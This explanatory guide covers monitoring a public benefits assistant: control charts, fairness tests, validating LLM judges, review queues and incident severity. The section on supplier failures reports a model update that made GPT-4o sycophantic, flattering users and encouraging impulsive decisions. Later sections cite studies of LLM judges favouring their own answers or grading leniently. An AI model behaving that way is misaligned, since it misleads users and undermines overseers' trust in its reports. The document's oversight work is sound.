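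A better approach is to let only a few charts trigger an alarm, such as those for the graded sample, the number of flags and the replayed questions. Staff can use the other charts to locate a fault once they know there is one. They can also grade another 400 answers from the same day before they escalate the alarm under the agency's rules. If the first result was due to chance, the second sample will very probably look normal.

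### Unequal treatment

A service can stay within all its limits while failing one group of people. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners still ask how to tell whether some groups suffer more adverse events, and that operators know little about who uses their systems.

Testers don't need to know who the users are if they use matched questions, which differ only in a personal attribute. The benefits assistant's specification has 200 pairs of questions about the hardship fund, with one question in each pair in fluent English and the other in broken English. Testers could also change a name to one that suggests a different ethnic group, but they shouldn't vary age if the benefit has an age limit.

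Suppose that in 18 of the 200 pairs, only one of the two answers mentions the fund. Some of these differences will be random, so their direction matters as well as their number. If the fluent version got the mention in 14 of these pairs and the broken version in the other four, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the gap. If the fluent version alone gets the mention in 5% of pairs and the broken version alone in 1%, the agency would need about 290 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A test with 200 pairs could easily miss it.

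Matched questions are artificial, and real people write in ways that testers don't expect. The agency should therefore also compare error rates in live answers. For two groups of equal size, with abnormal rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers to grade in each is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. Suppose 2% of English answers are abnormal and 0.2% of all answers are in Bengali, which amounts to 20 Bengali answers a day. The table shows how many Bengali answers the agency would have to grade and how long it would take to collect them.

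| Abnormal rate in Bengali | With an equal number of English answers | If the agency already knows the English rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,820 (191 days) | 1,750 (87 days) |
| 4% | 1,140 (57 days) | 480 (24 days) |
| 6% | 370 (19 days) | 140 (7 days) |

The last column is realistic because the daily review will already have covered thousands of English answers. But these times assume that staff grade every Bengali answer. The daily sample of 400 contains fewer than one Bengali answer on average, so collecting 480 would take about 600 days. An agency that relies on its general sample could give Bengali speakers wrong answers twice as often for well over a year before it had good evidence of the problem.

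Even a clear difference between the Bengali and English results can have more than one explanation. Bengali speakers may ask more often about a difficult topic, so the agency should compare answers within each topic. The Bengali graders may also be stricter than the English ones, which the agency can check by having bilingual staff grade some answers in both languages.

### Two supplier failures in 2025

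Most agencies buy their models, so a fault can start with a supplier that has far more data and engineers than the agency does. Two companies have described how their own checks failed.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

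OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automatic tests before release generally gave good results and that the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval. Two days of live use and user feedback made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version on Monday.

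OpenAI believes that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of the causes. User approval therefore probably contributed to the fault and then helped to hide it. A benefits agency that judges its assistant by ratings runs the same risk, because more people will be pleased to hear that they qualify than that they don't, whether or not it is true.

Anthropic's failure was technical. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September:

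- From 5 August, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour the figure reached 16%.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
- Another change that week exposed a hidden fault in the software that picks the next token, which sometimes discarded the most likely one.

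Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups did not reveal these faults, partly because Claude often recovered from a single mistake, which left its test scores almost unchanged. Users began to complain in early August, but at first the company could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It started an investigation in late August, when the complaints kept increasing. Privacy controls then slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations.

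The first fault would have been hard to see on a control chart too. If another 0.8% of the benefits assistant's answers became abnormal, the overall rate would rise from 2% to about 2.8%. With 400 graded answers a day, an ordinary chart would take about 17 days on average to give an alarm, and a CUSUM about half as long. The overall rate also hid how unevenly the fault affected people. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got one bad answer after another. Counting affected conversations as well as answers would help to show this.

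The Thai characters were easier to detect because a simple rule can check answers for unexpected scripts. Anthropic afterwards added such a test to its release process. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the live system, the supplier's equivalent of replaying questions every night.

A similar failure followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool to three changes in the product. At first, neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. One change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short. It had passed weeks of testing, but when engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. The API, which gives other organisations direct access to the models, was unaffected. A log of the model's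 version alone would not have shown the cause, because the fault was in the software around the model.

In all three cases, user feedback revealed what the tests had missed. A government agency should make it easy to report a bad answer and should chart the reports by version. But it cannot rely on reports as much as these companies did, because claimants can rarely spot a wrong deadline, whereas the companies' users could see flattery, stray Thai characters and broken code. Rao and colleagues also report a warning that most people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The agency has to rely on graded samples and replayed questions to catch wrong amounts and deadlines.

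## Testing whether the criteria work

The benefits agency's detector has an assumed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%. A real agency has to measure both by comparing the detector's flags with the judgments of graders who know the benefit. It also has to check how well the graders agree, because graders who contradict each other cannot show whether the detector is right.

### Building a labelled set

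A labelled set is a collection of answers that experts have graded as normal or abnormal. The answers should come from the service's own log, because claimants write less clearly than the staff who invent test questions.

A random sample represents the traffic fairly but contains few abnormal answers. Of 1,000 random answers from the benefits assistant, about 20 will be abnormal. If the detector flags 18 of these, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The agency can add answers that are more likely to be abnormal, such as those on difficult topics. But if it takes all its abnormal answers from the detector's own flags, the detector will appear to catch every abnormal answer.

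Grading could work like this:

1. Two experts grade each answer separately, without seeing the detector's score.
2. Software compares their verdicts.
3. The experts discuss each disagreement, and a third person decides if they cannot.
4. The owner of the criterion rewrites any rule that the experts read differently.
5. The agency locks away part of the set, so that nobody can adjust the detector to fit it.

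Experts often work out what they want from an answer only while grading. AIQMI's casebook calls this "criteria drift" and recommends updating the grading manual as it happens. The experts should then regrade the answers they started with. The casebook says a few hundred graded answers are enough to check an LLM judge's instructions. That is reasonable for common faults, but a few hundred random answers would contain too few rare faults to measure the judge's sensitivity to them.

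### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who each call 98% of answers normal will agree on about 96% of them even if they grade at random. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two experts grade 200 answers, with extra abnormal ones included:

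| | Second expert: abnormal | Second expert: normal |
|---|---|---|
| **First expert: abnormal** | 40 | 12 |
| **First expert: normal** | 8 | 140 |

The two experts agree on 180 of 200 answers, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.90. The first expert calls 26% of the answers abnormal and the second 24%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.26 × 0.24 + 0.74 × 0.76 = 0.625. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375, or 0.73.

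When abnormal answers are rare, kappa can be low even when experts agree on most answers. If two experts each call four of 200 randomly chosen answers abnormal, and only one answer is flagged by both, they agree on 97% of the answers but kappa is 0.23. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports the same effect in a comparison of LLM judges with human graders. One judge had a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation and about −0.02 on another that was very rare. An agency should therefore publish the four counts used to calculate kappa along with kappa itself, and compare kappas only when they come from the same set of answers.

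No kappa is high enough for every purpose, so the agency should choose its minimum before grading starts. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) did this with Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows more than two graders. The minimums were 0.80 for whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 for a three-way label. The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49, so the paper drew no conclusion about whether the LLM judges were adequate. One judge agreed with the experts (κ = 0.59) more than the experts agreed with each other (0.48), which could easily have been mistaken for a success. If the benefits agency's experts fall short of the minimum, the agency should clarify the specification before testing any detector.

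### Planting errors

Staff can also create abnormal answers of known kinds and count how many the detector flags. They should include harmless changes too, which should leave the verdict as it was. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates both kinds of test for LLM judges. For the benefits assistant, the changes might be:

| Change to a correct answer | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The payment becomes £80 instead of £84 | Flag |
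| The deadline runs from the date of a decision, not the day the person stopped work | Flag |
| The answer to a hospital patient loses the exception for late claims | Flag |
| A list becomes a paragraph | Same verdict as before |
| The answer gains two sentences of padding | Same verdict as before |

If the agency tests its detector on 100 examples of each type of error, it might find that the detector catches 97 of the wrong amounts but only 40 of the missing exceptions. Averaging these figures would not give the detector's overall sensitivity, because the types of error are not equally common in live use.

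Clumsy edits to an answer are easy to spot, so it is better to alter the source and let a model write the wrong answer. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) did this with questions about news and other topics. For example, it changed a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35% in every passage that mentioned it. Three models answered from the altered passages, and the same three then judged the answers against the original passages. The judges caught 84.6% of the answers that repeated only the planted error, but only 66.7% of those that gave both the true and the false figure.

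The judges also flagged some answers that had avoided the planted error. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that none was actually false. Each involved another real error, a labelling mistake or an unclear case. An agency should have someone check the whole answer before it counts a flag as false.

### How well LLM judges agree with experts

An LLM judge needs the same validation as any other detector but doesn't always get it. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that only 13 of 49 studies had tested their judge for bias.

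The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites 13 studies in which LLM judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. On a set of conversations where people had chosen the better of two replies, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. For example, a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Part of this gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. On questions with objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and one judge that ranked 5th on the conversations ranked 20th. A judge's score on a public benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how it will grade benefits answers.

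A consistent judge can still be biased. Two of the judges almost always repeated their own verdicts but clearly favoured replies based on their position in the pair.

The closest case to a benefits assistant is a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and human raters score its answers from 0 to 2. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.40 for groundedness but only 0.14 for correctness, on which GPT-5.4 gave an average score of 1.44 and the raters 1.24. Lenient judging is especially dangerous in law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), the older GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam. Although it had the correct analysis, it gave higher marks than the official examiners and missed many of the legal weaknesses they found.

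Agreement can also vary widely between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with clinicians' verdicts on replies to people showing signs of psychosis. The average kappa was 0.66, but individual kappa values ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the judge and the criterion. The benefits agency should validate its judge separately on each criterion, including accuracy and completeness.

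### Preference for length, layout and family

Studies disagree about whether judges still prefer long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same models by padding answers to almost three times their length without adding content. Llama 3.3 70B chose the padded version far more often than the original, and both Gemini models also preferred it. GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. Since the models were the same, the difference probably comes from the method. Padding is the more direct test, because in ordinary pairs of answers length varies along with many other things.

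Layout had a larger effect than length. Four of Soumik's five judges chose the version with headings and lists 73% to 97% of the time, although the content was identical. Two human graders chose it 57% of the time on average.

A judge model may also favour its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. To control for the quality of the answer, they compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were not told who had written the answers, so the likely cause is that a model applies the same standards when it judges as when it writes.

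Judges' preference for their own model's answers seems much weaker when they check facts against a source. Selvam and Ghosh found that judges caught planted errors in their own model's answers only 0.5 percentage points less often than other judges did, a difference that could easily be chance. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test graded against written criteria, also found no strong pattern of self-preference. An agency can probably use the same model family to write answers and to check their groundedness. For looser criteria, such as overall quality, it should choose a judge from another family.

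### Sensitivity to wording

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judges give the same verdict when their instructions are reworded without changing the meaning. For example, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another whether it was "accurate". Each judge also received each instruction twice, so that the researchers could subtract its ordinary inconsistency. Beyond this inconsistency, rewording reduced agreement by 6 percentage points on yes-or-no questions about facts and by 18 points on ratings from one to five.

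Models have particular trouble with negatively worded criteria. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, worded 12 criteria for counselling conversations in several ways. Six low-cost models changed their verdict between two wordings with the same meaning in 11% to 15% of cases. With a Korean rule that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing", one model correctly noted that the counsellor had given a summary, then marked the rule as broken. Claude wrote all the test material and no person checked it, so a few of the pairs may have differed slightly in meaning. Even so, "The answer states the deadline" is a safer criterion than "The answer does not omit the deadline".

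Researchers have tested several remedies for these weaknesses:

| Remedy | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide which model wrote the answer | Ansari and colleagues | No help: self-preference was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown |
| Remove the written criteria | Ansari and colleagues | No help: self-preference stayed at about 1.2 places |
| Reduce a five-point scale to two categories | Bellibatlu and colleagues | Removed 59% of the effect of rewording |
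| Ask for reasons before the verdict | Han and Kim | Kappa between judges rose from 0.55 to 0.64 in Korean and from 0.71 to 0.78 in English |
| Combine criteria, step-by-step reasoning and both orders of a pair | Soumik | Agreement with people rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with smaller gains for the other three |
| Weight three judges by calibration instead of equally | *CAREBench* | Kappa with people was 0.55 instead of 0.50 |

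Adding more model judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite research in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. For a benefits assistant, positively worded yes-or-no criteria are the best place to start, since they cost nothing extra to run.

### Correcting a measured rate

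The share of answers a detector flags is not the share that is abnormal, because it includes false flags and leaves out missed answers:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The benefits agency's detector flags 6.7% of answers, so the corrected estimate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85, or 2.0%.

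A small error in the specificity changes the result a great deal:

| Actual specificity | Estimated share of abnormal answers |
|---|---|
| 96% | 3.1% |
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 94% | 0.8% |
| 93% | −0.4%, which is impossible |

Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only to 2.3%.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

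Here f is the flagged share of n answers, t is the estimated true rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, which the agency measured on m₁ abnormal and m₀ normal answers. With 100 abnormal and 500 normal answers in the labelled set, the 95% margin is about 2.3 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 0% to 4.3%. If experts instead graded 600 random answers and counted the abnormal ones, the margin would be about 1.1 points.

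For a fault this rare, counting is therefore better than correcting. The correction is more useful for tracking daily changes, because the same error in specificity affects every day's estimate and largely cancels out when days are compared. If the flagged share rises from 6.7% to 7.55%, the true rate has risen by about one percentage point, as long as the detector's error rates have not changed.

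That condition often goes untested. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. It measured the judge's error rates on pairs of comments that included AI reviews, then had to assume the same rates for pairs written entirely by people. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates measured on a set chosen for convenience can distort the correction if the riskiest cases are also the hardest to judge.

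*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula is unstable when the detector is weak. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the denominator would be 0.2, and an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimate by five points.

### Sampling the unflagged answers

Reviewers who read only flagged answers can measure precision, but they can't tell what the detector missed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an extreme case at their own company, which runs a food-ordering assistant, in *Catching One in Five*. In 100 generated test conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers found 23 separate defects.

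The cause was partly a software mistake. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and nobody had connected it to the LLM judge's scores. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate still passed them all. An agency should send planted errors through the whole system to confirm that a bad score produces a flag.

A small sample of unflagged answers can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose staff read 300 of the benefits assistant's 9,330 unflagged answers and find nothing wrong. If 1% of the unflagged answers were abnormal, staff would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding none. The true rate could therefore plausibly be as high as about 1%, or 93 missed answers a day. (This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.) The detector catches 180 abnormal answers a day, so if it missed 93, its sensitivity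 would be 66%, not 90%.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time. The agency divides the unflagged answers into groups, takes a random sample from each, and multiplies each group's error rate by the group's size. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and staff grade 1,000 answers from each of three groups over a month:

| Detector's score | Unflagged answers a day | Abnormal in sample of 1,000 | Estimated missed answers a day |
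|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 500 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 984 | 4 | 4 |
| Below 0.2 | 7,846 | 1 | 8 |
| **Total** | **9,330** | **25** | **22** |

Ignoring the group sizes would give an estimate of 25 ÷ 3,000 × 9,330, or about 78 missed answers a day. That is too high because the riskiest group makes up a third of the sample but only 5% of the unflagged answers.

With equal samples from each group, the estimate of 22 is no more precise than one from a simple random sample of 3,000, but staff get 25 missed answers to learn from instead of about seven. The lowest-scoring group still needs a sizeable sample, because it contains the errors that the detector rates as safest, such as last year's £80 copied from an outdated page.

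An agency that already grades 400 random answers a day for a control chart grades about 11,000 unflagged answers a month, so it may not need to stratify by score. It should still stratify by language and subject, because a random sample will include hardly any answers in Bengali and few about rare but costly problems such as late claims from hospital patients.

### What complaints and ratings can show

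Few users rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that developers using a coding assistant gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 0.6% of its replies. At that rate, the benefits assistant would get 60 ratings a day. If people were equally likely to rate normal and abnormal answers, only one of those ratings would be for an abnormal answer.

People can report only the errors they notice, and a confident answer gives them little reason to look for any. DSIT says GOV.UK Chat shows its source pages and encourages users to check them. Users may still not follow the links. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), users of conversational assistants said they relied on gut feeling and skipped verification when they were short of time. Some left instead of continuing to correct an assistant that had gone off track.

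The type of error also affects who complains. People wrongly told that they qualify will find out when the agency rejects their claim, perhaps weeks later, and may complain to the claims office instead of the team that runs the assistant. People wrongly told that they don't qualify are unlikely to complain at all, so complaints will reveal a smaller share of these errors, which deprive people of money.

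Satisfaction surveys measure users' opinions of a service, not the accuracy of its answers. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 73% of surveyed users found the service useful and 64% were satisfied, while experts and automated tools put its accuracy at 90%.

User feedback is still worth reading because it can identify faults that a judge overlooks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models improve answers with and without users' comments. The versions written without the comments fixed the users' problems less often, yet an LLM judge preferred them in most settings. For each complaint, the agency should find the answer in the log and check whether the detector flagged it. If it did not, staff can add the answer to the test set and plant similar errors. The agency should not use the number of complaints to estimate the error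 rate.

### When to test again

A validation result applies to one detector, with one set of instructions, on one kind of traffic. The agency should repeat the tests after any of these changes:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, settings or instructions | The labelled set and the planted errors |
| The assistant's model or writing style | The planted errors, and new labels for a sample of the new answers |
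| The law or the specification | Grading of every affected answer in the labelled set |
| A new benefit, language or group of users | A new labelled sample for that group |
| The software through which the judge runs | The labelled set, with each answer judged twice |

The last row is worth including because Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the same model's answers were less consistent when they ran it inside an agent program than when they called it directly. The labels need the same care as the reference table, because both go out of date when the law changes.

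Some changes happen without notice, so the agency also needs a regular check, perhaps every month. A change in the share of answers flagged can prompt an earlier check. If that share rises from 6.7% to 7.7%, for example, either the assistant is giving more abnormal answers or the detector's specificity has fallen from 95% to 94%. Grading some of the flagged answers helps to show which. Usually about 27% of them are abnormal. That figure will rise to about 37% if the assistant has got worse, and fall to about 23% if the detector has. A sample of 200 flagged answers is usually enough to tell the difference. If the detector has got worse, the agency should revalidate it before relying on any more of its scores.

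## From a flag to a decision

Even a well-tested detector leaves the benefits agency with 670 flagged answers a day, of which about 490 are normal. Staff have to find the 180 abnormal ones, correct them, and work out whether they are isolated mistakes or signs of a larger fault. Before launch, the agency should agree on the steps for doing this and on who may switch the assistant off.

### What happens to one flagged answer

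Take the woman who has just stopped work because of illness. The assistant tells her that she has six months to claim, but the retrieved page gives her three. The groundedness check takes ten seconds, so the agency runs it after she has seen the answer. It flags the deadline, and the following steps begin:

1. Software adds a warning below the answer, but she has already closed the app.
2. Triage puts the flag near the top of the queue, because a wrong deadline can cost someone a lot of money.
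3. A reviewer opens the trace, compares the answer with the specification and confirms that it is abnormal.
4. The reviewer gives it a severity level, which determines who takes charge and how quickly.
5. Staff correct the fault and search the log for other people who got the same wrong deadline.
6. The agency tries to tell those people.
7. Someone finds out why the error happened.
8. The owner of the criterion decides whether the test or its cut-off needs to change.

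The automatic response in step 1 depends on the fault and on whether the check finishes before the user sees the answer.

| Response | When it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | It contains another person's bank details | A false flag leaves someone with no answer |
| Replace part of the answer | The correct rate or deadline is in the reference table | The table covers only a few facts |
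| Add a warning | The user can easily check the claim | Almost three in four warnings would be needless, so people may learn to ignore them |
| Hand over to staff | The person's circumstances are complicated | At ten minutes each, 670 conversations would take 112 hours a day |

Triage settles only the order in which reviewers read the flags. A sensible way to rank them is to multiply the probability that each answer is abnormal by the estimated loss if it is. Using the losses estimated earlier, an eligibility answer with a 20% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of about £22 (20% of £109), while an opening-hours answer with a 60% chance has an expected loss of £4.80 (60% of £8). Reviewers should therefore read the eligibility answer first, although it is much less likely to be wrong. Software can also group flags that involve the same page so that one reviewer handles them together.

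Reviewers need a third verdict besides "abnormal" and "normal" for answers whose classification depends on a point the specification doesn't cover. Those answers should go to the owner of the criterion. If reviewers have to guess, their guesses will end up in the labelled set as if they were facts.

Telling the woman about the mistake may be the hardest step, because she used the assistant anonymously and left no address. The agency can show a correction when she next opens the app and put a notice on the page about claims. It can also ask late claimants whether they relied on the assistant. It may then accept a late claim only if the law allows it, and the law did not help Charles Richmond. *Statement 38*, the Australian rules on monitoring, tells agencies to give people ways to report problems and contest outcomes, and to consider making some of these anonymous.

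To find the cause, staff start with the passages in the trace. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes three possible origins of a RAG fault: bad data in the index, a problem with an outside service, and hallucination by the model. If the retrieved passage gave three months, the model misread it or relied on its training. If the passage gave six, the fault is in the page or the search, and changing the model won't help.

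False flags can also lead to changes. If reviewers keep rejecting flags on "£168 a fortnight", the number check should be changed to convert weekly rates. Only the owner should approve such a change. The agency should then rerun the labelled set and the planted errors, because a rule that removes false flags can also let real errors through.

### Grading severity

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 39* requires Australian agencies to give each incident a severity level and deal with it promptly, but it sets no levels, triggers or time limits, so agencies have to write their own severity scale. It also requires clear procedures for finding root causes, steps to correct faults and prevent new ones, and detailed logs. Although the wider standard uses the word "must", agencies are only "encouraged" to begin applying it, according to IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework*.

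The following scale is purely illustrative. The agency would have to adjust it to its own benefits, staff and legal duties.

| Level | Trigger | Time limit, counted from the flag | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | An abnormal answer that is unlikely to cost anyone much, such as one with a link to the home page | Correct within 10 working days | Content manager |
| 2. Moderate | An answer that could cost one person money or a benefit, such as a wrong deadline | Confirm within 4 hours; correct within 1 working day | Head of policy for the benefit |
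| 3. Serious | The same costly error in 20 or more answers, or good evidence of unequal treatment | Switch off the topic within 2 hours; start contacting people within 2 working days | Head of service |
| 4. Critical | Disclosure of another person's data, advice that endangers someone, or a serious fault that staff cannot contain | Suspend the assistant within 15 minutes | Duty officer, acting alone if necessary |

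The time limits start when a flag is raised. If they started at confirmation, a flag could wait two weeks for a reviewer and the agency could still report that it had met every target. No single flag can reveal unequal treatment, so the time limit for those cases would start at the alarm or test result.

The triggers depend on the harm an error could do and how far it has spread. Waiting for proof of harm would be too slow, because people wrongly told they don't qualify rarely complain. The level can also rise. The woman's wrong deadline starts at level 2 but moves to level 3 if a search of the log finds 25 other people with the same answer. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) allows for this by including a "series of events" in its definition of an AI incident.

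### How many reviewers the queue needs

If a reviewer spends four minutes on each flag, 670 flags take about 45 hours. Six reviewers working seven and a half hours each would need one day to get through them.

Six reviewers is a low estimate, because it leaves no time for breaks, training or holidays. An assistant that runs every day produces 4,690 flags a week, which take about 313 hours to read. A reviewer who reads flags for six hours a day, five days a week and 44 weeks a year averages about 25 hours a week. On those assumptions, the agency needs 12 or 13 reviewers. Grading the random sample of 400 answers takes another 27 hours a day at the same speed.

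Follow-up can take longer than reading the answers. If staff spent 20 minutes on each of the 180 abnormal answers, they would need another 60 hours a day. They can manage this workload only by finding the faults that many of these answers share and correcting each fault once.

Suppose the agency has only three reviewers on duty, with 22.5 hours between them. They could cope in several ways:

| What the three reviewers do | Flags read | Abnormal answers found |
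|---|---|---|
| Read a random half of the flags | 335 | About 90 |
| Spend two minutes on each flag and recognise only half the faults | 670 | 90 |
| Raise the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 and read each flag properly | 346 | 150 |

Raising the cut-off is clearly the best of these options if the detector's scores are informative. But it implies the lower cost ratio worked out earlier, and the agency should record that openly.

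Many agencies would probably let the queue grow. With three reviewers, the backlog increases by about 333 flags a day. After ten days it contains more than 3,300, and a new flag waits ten days for review. Some claimants will miss their deadlines in that time.

An unread queue may also create a legal risk. デジタル社会推進会議幹事会 warns Japanese ministries that they may have to act once they know, or objectively could know, that a system is infringing someone's rights. If they then fail to act, they can be more likely to be held responsible. An infringement flagged two weeks earlier could plausibly count as something the ministry could have known about, even if no one had read the flag.

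Without the random sample, the agency can't estimate how many abnormal answers the detector misses. The team may be tempted to cut the sample because nobody outside the team would notice. Grading 200 random answers a day would be better than grading none.

### Reviewers who stop looking

Even with enough reviewers, the agency can't assume they will read the last flag of the day as carefully as the first. If the flags have a precision of 27%, a reviewer who marks every flagged answer "normal" will be right 73% of the time.

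Alarm fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alarms after many false ones. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Both are familiar problems in hospital wards and aircraft cockpits. In a review queue, automation bias can lead a reviewer to miss an error in the assistant's fluent answer or to confirm a false flag from the detector.

Missed errors reduce the sensitivity of the whole process:

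share of abnormal answers caught = detector's sensitivity × share that reviewers recognise

If the reviewers recognise 80% of the abnormal answers they read, the agency catches 72% of all abnormal answers (0.90 × 0.80). Of the day's 200 abnormal answers, the detector flags 180 and the reviewers recognise 144 of those.

Tired reviewers can also make a good detector look bad. If they confirm only 144 of the 670 flags, its precision appears to be 21% instead of 27%. A manager might conclude that the detector has got worse and raise the cut-off, and the agency would then miss even more abnormal answers.

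The agency can measure how attentive its reviewers are by adding answers with known verdicts to the queue. Ten abnormal and ten normal answers a day would add 80 minutes of work. After 20 working days, the agency would have 200 verdicts on known abnormal answers, enough to estimate an 80% recognition rate to within about six percentage points. Reviewers should know that the agency does this, and staff should remove the planted answers before calculating precision or updating the log.

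*Statement 38* also requires agencies to assess whether human oversight works. It suggests that interviewing people and watching them use the system can reveal more than a survey. An observer might notice, for example, that reviewers never open the source page because it loads slowly. Putting the relevant passage beside the flagged claim would then help more than another training course.

Hiding the detector's score until the reviewer gives a verdict should reduce automation bias, but the reviewer still knows that the answer was flagged as suspect. Mixing the random sample into the same queue removes that clue. It also makes abnormal answers rarer in the queue, which might make them easier to overlook, so the agency should compare how often reviewers recognize them before and after the change.

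### Japan's risk cases

Serious errors may have to go beyond the agency. In Japan, DS-920 has a separate reporting chain for "risk cases". A risk case is one in which a risk particular to generative AI has materialised, or shows signs of doing so, and could have serious effects. The examples include:

- output so prejudiced or discriminatory that it could become a major social problem
- offensive or dangerous content
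- false information that a user relied on, to the disadvantage of the user or someone else
- content similar enough to an existing work that the rights holder asks for its removal
- an official record that is wrong because the system misheard speech

The woman's deadline would fit the third example if she relied on it and lost money. The definition also includes warning signs, so a ministry would not need to wait for such a loss.

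Each ministry's chief AI officer draws up a response procedure in advance. Employees who notice a particularly serious case report it promptly to that officer, who leads the response with the official who runs the system. The chief AI officer reports to the secretariat of a government-wide advisory board when the case occurs and again after the response. The board collects the cases and advises ministries on how to respond and prevent a repeat.

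Reporting every case to one board is useful because ministries often buy similar models, and a fault in one may soon appear in another. But デジタル社会推進会議幹事会 sets no time limits or severity levels. It tells officials only to consider the importance and extent of the effects, so one ministry could report within an hour and another after a month.

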